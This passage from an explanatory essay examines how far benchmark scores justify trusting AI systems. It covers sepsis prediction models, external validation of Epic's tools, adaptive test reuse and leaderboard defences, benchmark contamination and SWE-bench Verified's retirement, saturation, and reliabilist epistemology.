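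Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A case gets a label only if someone chose to act on it, and that choice depends on factors related to what the label would be. Reading a random sample of the unflagged clauses would let the firm estimate the number of misses. Without one, it can only put bounds on that number.

This problem is severe in medical records, for example in those for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted patients as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ damage and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counts as not having it. An alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, and the absence of an alert counts as a correct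 result.

An alert can also lead to the label that counts it as correct, because a doctor who sees it may order the culture and antibiotics that the sepsis definition requires. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed near their historical level after the hospitals adopted the new model. The hospitals had used alerts from an older model before then. Both facts make a large effect less likely, though the older alerts could have influenced the historical rates.

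### The Epic sepsis model

The older model is now a standard example of the risk of accepting a developer's figures. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (here, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't) between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

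Much of the gap seems to come from the labels. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could "predict" sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspected it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. That is fair, but a hospital buys such a model to find patients its doctors haven't yet noticed.

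Later studies tested Epic's other tools as well. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined 22 of them, covering more than 2.3 million patients. These are the AUCs for the five tools with more than one study:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies, pooled | Lowest and highest result |
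|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration tool did about as well as Epic said. Patel and colleagues list the readmission tool among three that fell short of Epic's range, but the evidence is thin because the interval from outside testing ends at 0.73, where Epic's range begins.

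Outside studies also use selected groups of patients. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients, who are probably harder to rank because they resemble each other more than patients in general do. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUC of 0.82, which is well below Epic's figure of 0.89 but halfway between it and the pooled figure.

One outside test can't establish how well a model will perform elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external results for the first sepsis model that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

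Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, and it beat the first version in all four. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the new version was trained on Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong and colleagues used, so this time the labels in development and testing matched. All four systems had also adjusted the model locally, so the study can't show how well it works without that adjustment.

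The results also show how prevalence and performance interact. At each site, the researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Share of other visits with a false alarm | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
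| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the fewest false alarms among patients without sepsis, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had kept its error rates but had Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of its alerts would have been right.

That calculation is hypothetical because error rates also depend on the patients. The model did better at sites where more of the sepsis began early, often in the emergency department, and worse at referral hospitals with more complex patients. The threshold that caught 60% of cases varied across sites from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients.

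The 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. Excluding them is reasonable when judging the model's predictions, but a hospital planning how many nurses should screen new arrivals needs the lower figure.

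### Does a better score at least mean a better system elsewhere?

On the copy of ImageNet, every model scored lower, but their ranking hardly changed. If that were true in general, a buyer could at least expect the top scorer to be the best in use.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models that were more accurate on data like their training data were also more accurate on data from elsewhere. This was true on several kinds of image task, including satellite and wildlife photographs. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies fell close to a line. The relationship held across different model designs, settings and amounts of training, but it was weaker in some cases, such as a set of tissue images and some artificial distortions of photographs.

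Critics argue that the pattern depends on which shifts a benchmark includes. A model can learn a shortcut, known as a spurious correlation, that works in its training data and fails elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model relied on the tube. It could then miss untreated patients, the ones a hospital most needs to find.

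A small calculation shows when such a shortcut breaks the line. Suppose that in the developer's contracts, a clause's position in the document gives the right label 95% of the time, while reading the text gives it 88% of the time. A version of the assistant that uses position for a share $s$ of clauses and reads the rest scores

$$A_{\text{test}}=0.88+s\,(0.95-0.88),\qquad A_{\text{new}}=0.88+s\,(c-0.88),$$

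where $c$ is how often position gives the right label at a new firm. If $c$ is 50%, a version that uses position for half the clauses gets 91.5% on the test and 69% at the new firm. One that always reads the text gets 88% at both, so the version with the better score is much worse in use. But if $c$ is 90%, the half-and-half version gets 89% at the new firm and looks better in both places. A benchmark built from that second firm's contracts couldn't reveal that the assistant relies on a shortcut.

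Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, develop this argument for benchmarks meant to test whether a model resists such shortcuts. They derive the conditions under which a shift in the data reveals reliance on a shortcut, and show that the strong positive relationship disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed that relationship. They conclude that success on those datasets is poor evidence that a model resists shortcuts.

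*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data negative. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched within standard test sets for groups of examples where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half the test set, although the overall relationship was positive. Because the search deliberately picked examples that broke the pattern, it shows that an average can hide such failures, but not how often a user would meet them.

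The two sides disagree more about which shifts matter than about the measurements. Miller and colleagues' results are good evidence that improving a model's performance on familiar data also improves it under many changes of camera, place or subject. Salaudeen and colleagues are right that a benchmark without a harmful shortcut can't test whether a model resists one. But such a benchmark can still be a fair sample of what some users will encounter.

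The range of ability among the models also matters. In Recht and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on the original ImageNet test ranged from 21% to 83%. Differences that large can produce a clear linear relationship between scores on the original and new tests, even if some models use shortcuts. The differences are much smaller when a law firm chooses between three assistants that all score around 92%, so a shortcut could easily determine which one ranks first.

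Even a perfect line would give the firm only a ranking. To estimate an error rate, the firm needs labelled clauses from its own contracts. With 200 randomly chosen clauses, a score of 84.5% would have a margin of error of about five points either way, which would be enough to rule out the advertised 92%. At \$20 a clause, the sample would cost \$4,000.

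## Does using the same test again and again make its scores untrustworthy?

The law firm paid \$4,000 to label its 200 clauses, so it will want to reuse them each time the developer releases an update. This does no harm if the results don't influence the updates. In adaptive reuse, however, the firm reports each score to the developer, who keeps whichever changes raised it, and the assistant gradually becomes fitted to those 200 clauses.

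*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes adaptive reuse of a test as an experimenter seeing the results of the first $i-1$ models before designing model $i$. This differs from reporting the best of ten variants that were all built before the developer saw any scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of a project, because a model built with knowledge of earlier test scores is no longer independent of the test.

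### How fast the error can grow

If a developer fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them all on $n$ cases, a standard result limits the chance that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The possible error for $k$ models tested on $n$ clauses therefore grows only as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. With 500 clauses and 95% confidence, the error is at most 6.1 percentage points for one model and 10.3 for any of a thousand.

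Once developers can respond to earlier scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is far faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On the contract test it would go as follows:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random labels for the 500 clauses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Label each clause by a majority vote of the lists kept, and submit the result.

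Each list in the vote does slightly better than a coin toss on these particular clauses, and voting combines these small advantages. The final list's expected score is roughly $\Phi(0.56\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 53% |
| 100 | 56% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 99% |

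Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, but that is enough to raise the result from 59% to 99%. The attacker has learned nothing about contracts and would still be guessing at random on a new clause.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to tell developers less. The operator of the leaderboard chooses a margin $\eta$, then handles each submission like this:

1. Compute its error on the hidden test data.
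2. If the error is lower than the best announced so far by more than $\eta$, announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, and treat it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. All other submissions get an answer the developer already has. This limits how many different histories of feedback are possible, and so how many different models the feedback could lead the developer to build. The proof then applies the bound for models fixed in advance to all of them at once. With a suitable margin, the announced best score is very likely to be within

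$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

of the true best, however the developer chooses the submissions. The number of submissions is back inside a logarithm.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every submission's score. Blum and Hardt needed this restriction because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen models.

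The guarantee is also loose in practice. Keeping the error within five points over 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence requires about 2,100 clauses under the bound for models fixed in advance, but several hundred thousand under the Ladder's proof.

A second version of the Ladder calculates the margin from the differences between the new model's results and the previous best model's on each test case. The operator announces a new score only if the error falls by more than $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Suppose an update to the assistant corrects eight of its 40 errors and introduces three new ones. The gain is 1.0 point and the margin is about 0.7, so the operator announces the new score. If the update introduced five new errors, the gain would be 0.6 points, less than the margin, and the developer would see the old score again.

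Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The rankings barely changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. The Ladder therefore did little harm to the contest, but there had been little overfitting for it to prevent.

A developer can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own history of feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case that requires test data in proportion to the number of accounts.

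### The reusable holdout

The second defence lets developers ask about any model, including ones that don't beat the record. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give developers full access to the training data but put a program called Thresholdout between them and the test data (the "holdout"). For each question, such as the accuracy of a new version, the program does the following:

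1. It computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, plus some random noise, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget $B$.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, a developer whose assistant scored 97% on its training clauses and 92% on the holdout would probably get an answer near 92% and use up one unit. If the scores were 93% and 92%, the developer would probably get 93% and learn only that the two scores were close. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much an answer can depend on any single record.

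Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ questions is within $\tau$ of the truth until the budget runs out, if the number of holdout cases is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so asking more of them weakens the protection only slightly. Questions use up the protection when they are about models that do much better on the training data than on the holdout.

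A simulation demonstrated the problem on pure noise. It used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. The analyst picked 500 features that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into a model. That model scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout, while Thresholdout's estimates stayed near 50%. In a second simulation, where 20 features did carry some information, the analyst could still find a good model using Thresholdout. Both simulations used looser settings than the proof requires.

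Both defences depend on an operator who keeps the answers secret and handles every query. Neither can protect a benchmark that anyone can download.

### What happened on Kaggle

The theory describes the worst case, and for years nobody knew how close ordinary practice came to it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle splits each contest's test data in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but their scores on the private part only at the end. If they had fitted their models to the public part, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

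Repeated use of the same test mostly did not make scores untrustworthy in 34 contests scored by accuracy. The average gap between public and private scores was usually within two points and as likely to be negative as positive. The busiest contest received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores matched closely. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest contests, two contests showed gaps of about one point, in opposite directions. Gaps were larger than chance alone would usually produce, especially among the top submissions, so there may have been some overfitting, but it was slight.

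Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the split between public and private data wasn't random. The others had very little data, such as a public test of 90 cases or brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers, partly because in some of them the gap shrank among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Still, in theory, overfitting should do the most damage on small tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, and a test of 500 clauses is much closer in size to the small outliers.

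This result changed opinions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by it. It also matched the findings from the copy of ImageNet, where the newest models hadn't lost the most accuracy. But both studies examined people trying to build good models, and the Kaggle contestants never saw the answers. An automated system that submitted thousands of versions and learned from every score could come closer to the worst case.

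### Why rankings can survive when scores don't

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt co-wrote both defences and the Kaggle study. The Ladder paper already gives part of his explanation for the mild results. Researchers who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves, and they learn little from their failed attempts.

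Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sets out the criticisms of benchmarks, including the risk that overfitting skews the picture of what models can do. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He defends them because models' rankings often carry over to new data even when their scores don't, as on the copy of ImageNet. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on the book describes a harder test of this using ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as researchers could make it. They retrained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order.

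A simple sum shows how this can happen. Write model $i$'s score as

$$S_i=a_i+b+e_i,$$

where $a_i$ is its true accuracy, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is an error of its own. The difference between two scores is $(a_i-a_j)+(e_i-e_j)$, so $b$ has no effect on the ranking. If three assistants are truly 92%, 90% and 88% accurate and years of tuning on the same test have added three points to each, the best one still comes first, though its score of 95% is three points too high.

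Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured $b$ directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained eight model designs on each of five datasets, using 30 random settings per design, and repeated this 30 times. Choosing settings by test score instead of by separate tuning data raised the average result by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When every design was tuned on the test set, the winner never changed, and only two pairs of adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. When only one design was tuned this way, it overtook a competitor in 18 of the 40 combinations of design and dataset.

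That is good evidence that inflation shared by all the scores leaves their ranking mostly intact. It is weaker evidence about adaptive reuse. The settings were chosen at random, not based on earlier scores, so the experiment mainly measures the winner's curse. Fregonara and colleagues note that more adaptive tuning methods could produce larger gaps.

ImageNot is also limited because it compares designs that researchers retrained on the new data, whereas a law firm buys a finished model. The explanation is incomplete, since the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* still lists as an open question why such heavily used benchmarks should give reliable rankings.

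### Contamination is a different problem

With adaptive reuse, developers learn about the test only through its scores. A score on 500 clauses has 501 possible values, which is less than nine bits, while an answer key with two possible labels per clause can hold 500 bits. Even someone using the best possible strategy would need at least 56 scores to work out the whole key. With contamination, the model can learn the whole key from its training data without anyone seeing a score.

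If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the test cases and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score is

$$S=c+(1-c)\,a.$$

An assistant that is 84% accurate on new clauses would score 92% if it had memorised half the test. Adding more clauses from the same published source wouldn't help, and neither would the Ladder or the reusable holdout, because the leak comes through the training data rather than the scores. Contamination also makes rankings less reliable. Developers train on different data, so it can add ten points to one model's score and none to another's, and its effect therefore belongs in $e_i$ rather than $b$.

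The size of this effect is hard to measure. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two popular programming tests by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. That similarity may not cause the whole gap, because problems with many near-copies online are probably also more routine.

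### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, asks a model to fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A fix passes if it satisfies the project's own tests, which the model can't see. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI hired software engineers to check 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. OpenAI kept 500 and announced them as a new benchmark in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). AI companies soon routinely reported scores on it when they launched models.

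In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons to distrust further gains.

One is faulty problems. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

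- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which a model had struggled with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

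The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems. Gemini did so in one case when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an option that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the project's release notes.

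The two faults make each other worse, because when a test demands something the task leaves out, a model that has seen the answer has an advantage over one that is merely good at programming. The audit shows that leaks happened at all three companies, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points they added or separate their effect from that of developers adapting to 18 months of published scores.

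OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in which its checks had found fewer and milder leaks. According to Ganhotra, the top score on Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI found that about 30% of those problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual problems in either case, so outsiders can't check them.

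### Do private tests last longer?

Keeping test questions private should reduce contamination, and many people expect it to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested that expectation on 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart, and measure this by comparing the best score $s_1$ with the fifth best:

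$$\text{saturation}=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

$SE$ is the standard error of the difference. The index is near 1 when the top five are closer together than chance error, and near 0 when they are far apart. For 29 of the 60, it was 0.7 or higher, the paper's threshold for high saturation.

Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, far too few to settle the question. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks in general would run from 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues are right that keeping a benchmark private doesn't guarantee it will stay unsaturated, but a sample this small could easily miss a real advantage.

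Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, and those written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The count of 29 also depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the calculation uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. If the best model scored 92% on such a test and the fifth best scored 90%, the index would be 0.95, or "very high". With all 500 questions counted, it would be 0.29, or "low". When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% kept the same label.

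A test can also be saturated without its scores being inflated. Five assistants that all label 99% of new clauses correctly would saturate a test, and a lawyer could rely on any of them. A private test might saturate as quickly as a public one and still give more accurate scores, because models that have never seen the questions can get top scores only by getting better at the task.

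## When does an average score justify relying on a single answer?

Even if the law firm's test gives an accurate average for its own contracts, a lawyer still has to decide whether to accept the assistant's label for each clause. She should follow the assistant if, given everything she can see, it is more likely than she is to be right about that clause. She should also weigh how serious an error would be and how much time her own review would take.

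### The lawyer against the assistant

Let $x$ stand for what the lawyer can see about a clause, and let $p_A(x)$ and $p_U(x)$ be the assistant's and her own chances of labelling such a clause correctly. Working it out herself costs $c$, and an error costs $L$ whoever makes it. Following the assistant then costs $(1-p_A(x))L$ on average, and working alone costs $c+(1-p_U(x))L$. She should follow the assistant when

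$$p_A(x)>p_U(x)-\frac{c}{L}.$$

For a user who never makes mistakes, $p_U(x)$ is 1 and this becomes the earlier threshold of $1-c/L$.

Real lawyers do make mistakes. Suppose this one is right on 90% of easy clauses and 80% of hard ones, while the assistant keeps its rates of 97% and 72%. Leaving costs aside for the moment, she could follow three policies:

| Policy | A fifth of clauses hard (advertised mix) | Half of clauses hard |
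|---|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant | 92% | 84.5% |
| Always work alone | 88% | 85% |
| Follow on easy clauses only | 93.6% | 88.5% |

If she compared only the averages, she would let the assistant label everything on the advertised mix and would ignore it at the firm with more hard clauses. In both places she would do better to follow it on easy clauses only. That policy is best for any mix of the two, because it compares her with the assistant on each kind of clause separately. In general,

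$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_A(x),p_U(x))\big]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb{E}[p_A(x)],\,\mathbb{E}[p_U(x)]\big).$$

The left side is the accuracy of someone who picks the better labeller for each kind of case, and the right side is the accuracy of someone who always picks the same one.

The lawyer has to recognise which clauses are hard, but she doesn't need to be very good at it. If she sorts 80% of clauses correctly at the firm where half are hard, her accuracy is 87.0%, still above the 85% she gets alone. Sorting by coin toss would give 84.75%. The 87.0% figure assumes that the clauses she sorts wrongly are otherwise typical, but the assistant may be especially likely to make mistakes on hard clauses that look easy.

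Costs can change whether she should rely on the assistant. At the earlier costs of \$20 and \$200, $c/L$ is ten percentage points, so she should follow the assistant on hard clauses if it is right more than 70% of the time, and it is right 72% of the time. Following it costs an average of \$56 per hard clause, while doing the work herself costs \$60, even though she is more accurate. The earlier advice to read the hard clauses assumed that she would catch every error. With her actual error rate, reading them saves money only if a mistake costs more than \$250.

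The developer's test is too imprecise to settle a question this close, because its interval for hard clauses, 63% to 81%, includes both the 70% threshold and the lawyer's own 80%.

The lawyer can also use the assistant as a second opinion. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a review of the philosophical debate by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, points out that the person receiving a model's output is often an expert who has already formed a preliminary judgment, so part of the problem is how to combine the two. Suppose the lawyer labels each hard clause before she sees the assistant's answer. If their errors are independent, they agree on 63% of these clauses, and the shared label is right 91% of the time. On the other 37%, her label is right only 61% of the time, so those are the clauses to show a colleague. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the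 label is right.

### One answer, many success rates

Suppose the lawyer and the assistant agree on a hard clause at the firm where half the clauses are hard. The assistant's answer belongs to several groups at once:

| Group | Share of the assistant's answers that are right |
|---|---|
| All clauses in the developer's test | 92% |
| All clauses at this firm | 84.5% |
| Hard clauses | 72% |
| Hard clauses on which the lawyer independently agreed | 91% |
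| This answer alone | 0% or 100% |

The group whose success rate someone uses to judge a particular case is called its reference class. The first row is as true as the others, but a lawyer who knows the clause is hard would be wrong to use it.

Philosophers have debated a version of this question since the 1970s. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A single event has no success rate, so "reliable" has to describe a type of process. Every event belongs to many types, and the generality problem is how to choose among them. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) uses the example of a man named Jones who learns from the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. "Reading the local newspaper" is probably a reliable way to form beliefs, but "reading", which includes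 novels and horoscopes, probably isn't. The narrowest type contains only this one event, and it is perfectly reliable if Jones did win.

The type of process whose reliability is being measured can be too narrow or too broad. If the type covers only one answer, calling it "reliable" just means that the answer is true. If the type is very broad, answers of obviously different quality get the same rating, as when a single 92% score covers both a routine notice clause and an unusual liability cap. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman therefore ask for a principled rule for choosing the type, not one made up case by case.

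A developer who chooses a benchmark is choosing one of these types. Without a rule fixed in advance, the developer can look at the success rates first and then advertise the type with the highest rate.

James Beebe proposed a statistical rule that starts with processes that solve the same problem in the same way, splits a group whenever some feature changes its success rate, and stops when no further feature makes a difference. For contracts, the rule would separate hard clauses from easy ones and ignore the day of the week. Dutant and Olsson prove that the rule either fails to pick out a definite type or keeps splitting until every group contains only true beliefs or only false ones. The splitting can go that far because the assistant's mistakes will always share something that its right answers lack, even if it is only an odd combination of words. A lawyer who followed the rule to the end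 would need to know whether the label was right before she could look up its success rate.

Dutant and Olsson also survey other replies. Mark Heller argues that the right level of generality depends on context, which fits how people use scores. A partner deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the firm-wide average, while a lawyer with a liability cap needs the rate for hard clauses. Mark Wunderlich proposes giving each belief a set of reliability values, one for each type it belongs to. A developer who publishes results for every kind of clause does something similar. Several philosophers reply that rival theories of justification have the same problem, which may be true but doesn't help the lawyer choose a number.

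The rate she should use for her decision depends largely on what she can see, because she can split clauses only by features she can recognise and for which somebody has measured results. Two lawyers who notice different things about a clause may rightly use different rates for the same label. Reliabilists can't easily adopt this as their theory of justification, because they want justification to depend on how reliable a process is, not on what the believer can tell about it.

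The number of test results falls quickly as the groups get narrower. If the test contained ten hard shipping clauses and the assistant got seven right, its accuracy on such clauses could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Its accuracy on all hard clauses is less relevant but known much more precisely, so a sensible user would give weight to both. The problem is worse for general-purpose chatbots. Grote and colleagues ask how anyone can estimate performance precisely when a model's range of uses has no clear limits.

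### Reliable in some places

No classifier is reliable on every possible input. The contract assistant would label even a cake recipe "standard" or "needs a lawyer's attention". Requiring success on all possible inputs for justification seems too strict, because nobody could then be justified in believing the assistant's labels, even on the easiest clauses.

One response, which Grote and colleagues summarise, is to measure reliability only over a range of cases similar to the one at hand. The range has to be wide enough that success within it isn't an accident. A lawyer could then be justified in accepting an assistant's label on a software licence even if the assistant is unreliable on shipping contracts. This fits the decision rule well, but it needs a measure of similarity, and choosing one raises the generality problem again. For example, two liability caps can have nearly identical wording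 but very different legal effects.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, using the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. This is limited evidence about reliability, because an output can differ from local doctors' judgment without being wrong, and Durán also cites reports that IBM had exaggerated how well the system worked in the first place.

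Durán's broader theory is called computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one with a tendency to produce true outputs most of the time. Nobody needs to see inside the algorithm. The evidence for its reliability comes from three kinds of indicator:

- **Technical performance**, including accuracy, validation against real data, and a record of similar methods succeeding or failing.
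- **Scientific practice**, meaning whether experts built established concepts and theories into the system.
- **Social assessment**, such as debate, replication and further testing by the people who know the field.

Durán argues that a high score, as one of the technical indicators, can't establish reliability alone. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals, and reported an AUC of 0.954. (Durán describes this as classifying about 95% of the faces correctly, which isn't what an AUC measures.) When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. The drop is evidence that the original network had detected a real difference between the two sets of photos. It doesn't show that the difference was criminality, which depends on laws and social circumstances that can't be seen in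 a face.

A second case shows how an accurate prediction can mislead the person using it. A model that Rich Caruana and colleagues studied rated asthma patients with pneumonia as low-risk. According to Durán, the prediction was statistically accurate, but doctors would assume it was based on everyone receiving the same care, when care in the data varied with the patient's background. If asthma patients did well because hospitals treated them more intensively, the prediction would not apply to those a doctor sent home because of it.

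Assessment by others can narrow a claim to the cases where it holds. BenevolentAI's AI search system suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses, especially in people with poor immunity, and the team that suggested it largely accepted the concern.

Durán admits that the theory doesn't say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. Grote and colleagues object, more seriously, that a history of successful use and the trust of experts are good evidence only in a field that already knows how to judge such systems. AI is often introduced in fields that don't, such as criminal justice, where people still dispute how much judges should rely on an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding it is supposed to provide. The objection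 has less force for contract review, where a firm can have lawyers check a random sample of labels, than for a risk score whose errors may never be discovered.

### Is reliability enough?

Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that most people who use machine learning are already reliabilists without knowing it. In their birdwatching example, a novice and an expert both identify a bird correctly. The novice was guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even if she cannot explain how she recognised the bird. In the same way, users can be justified in believing a model that nobody can explain, provided it is reliable on cases like theirs.

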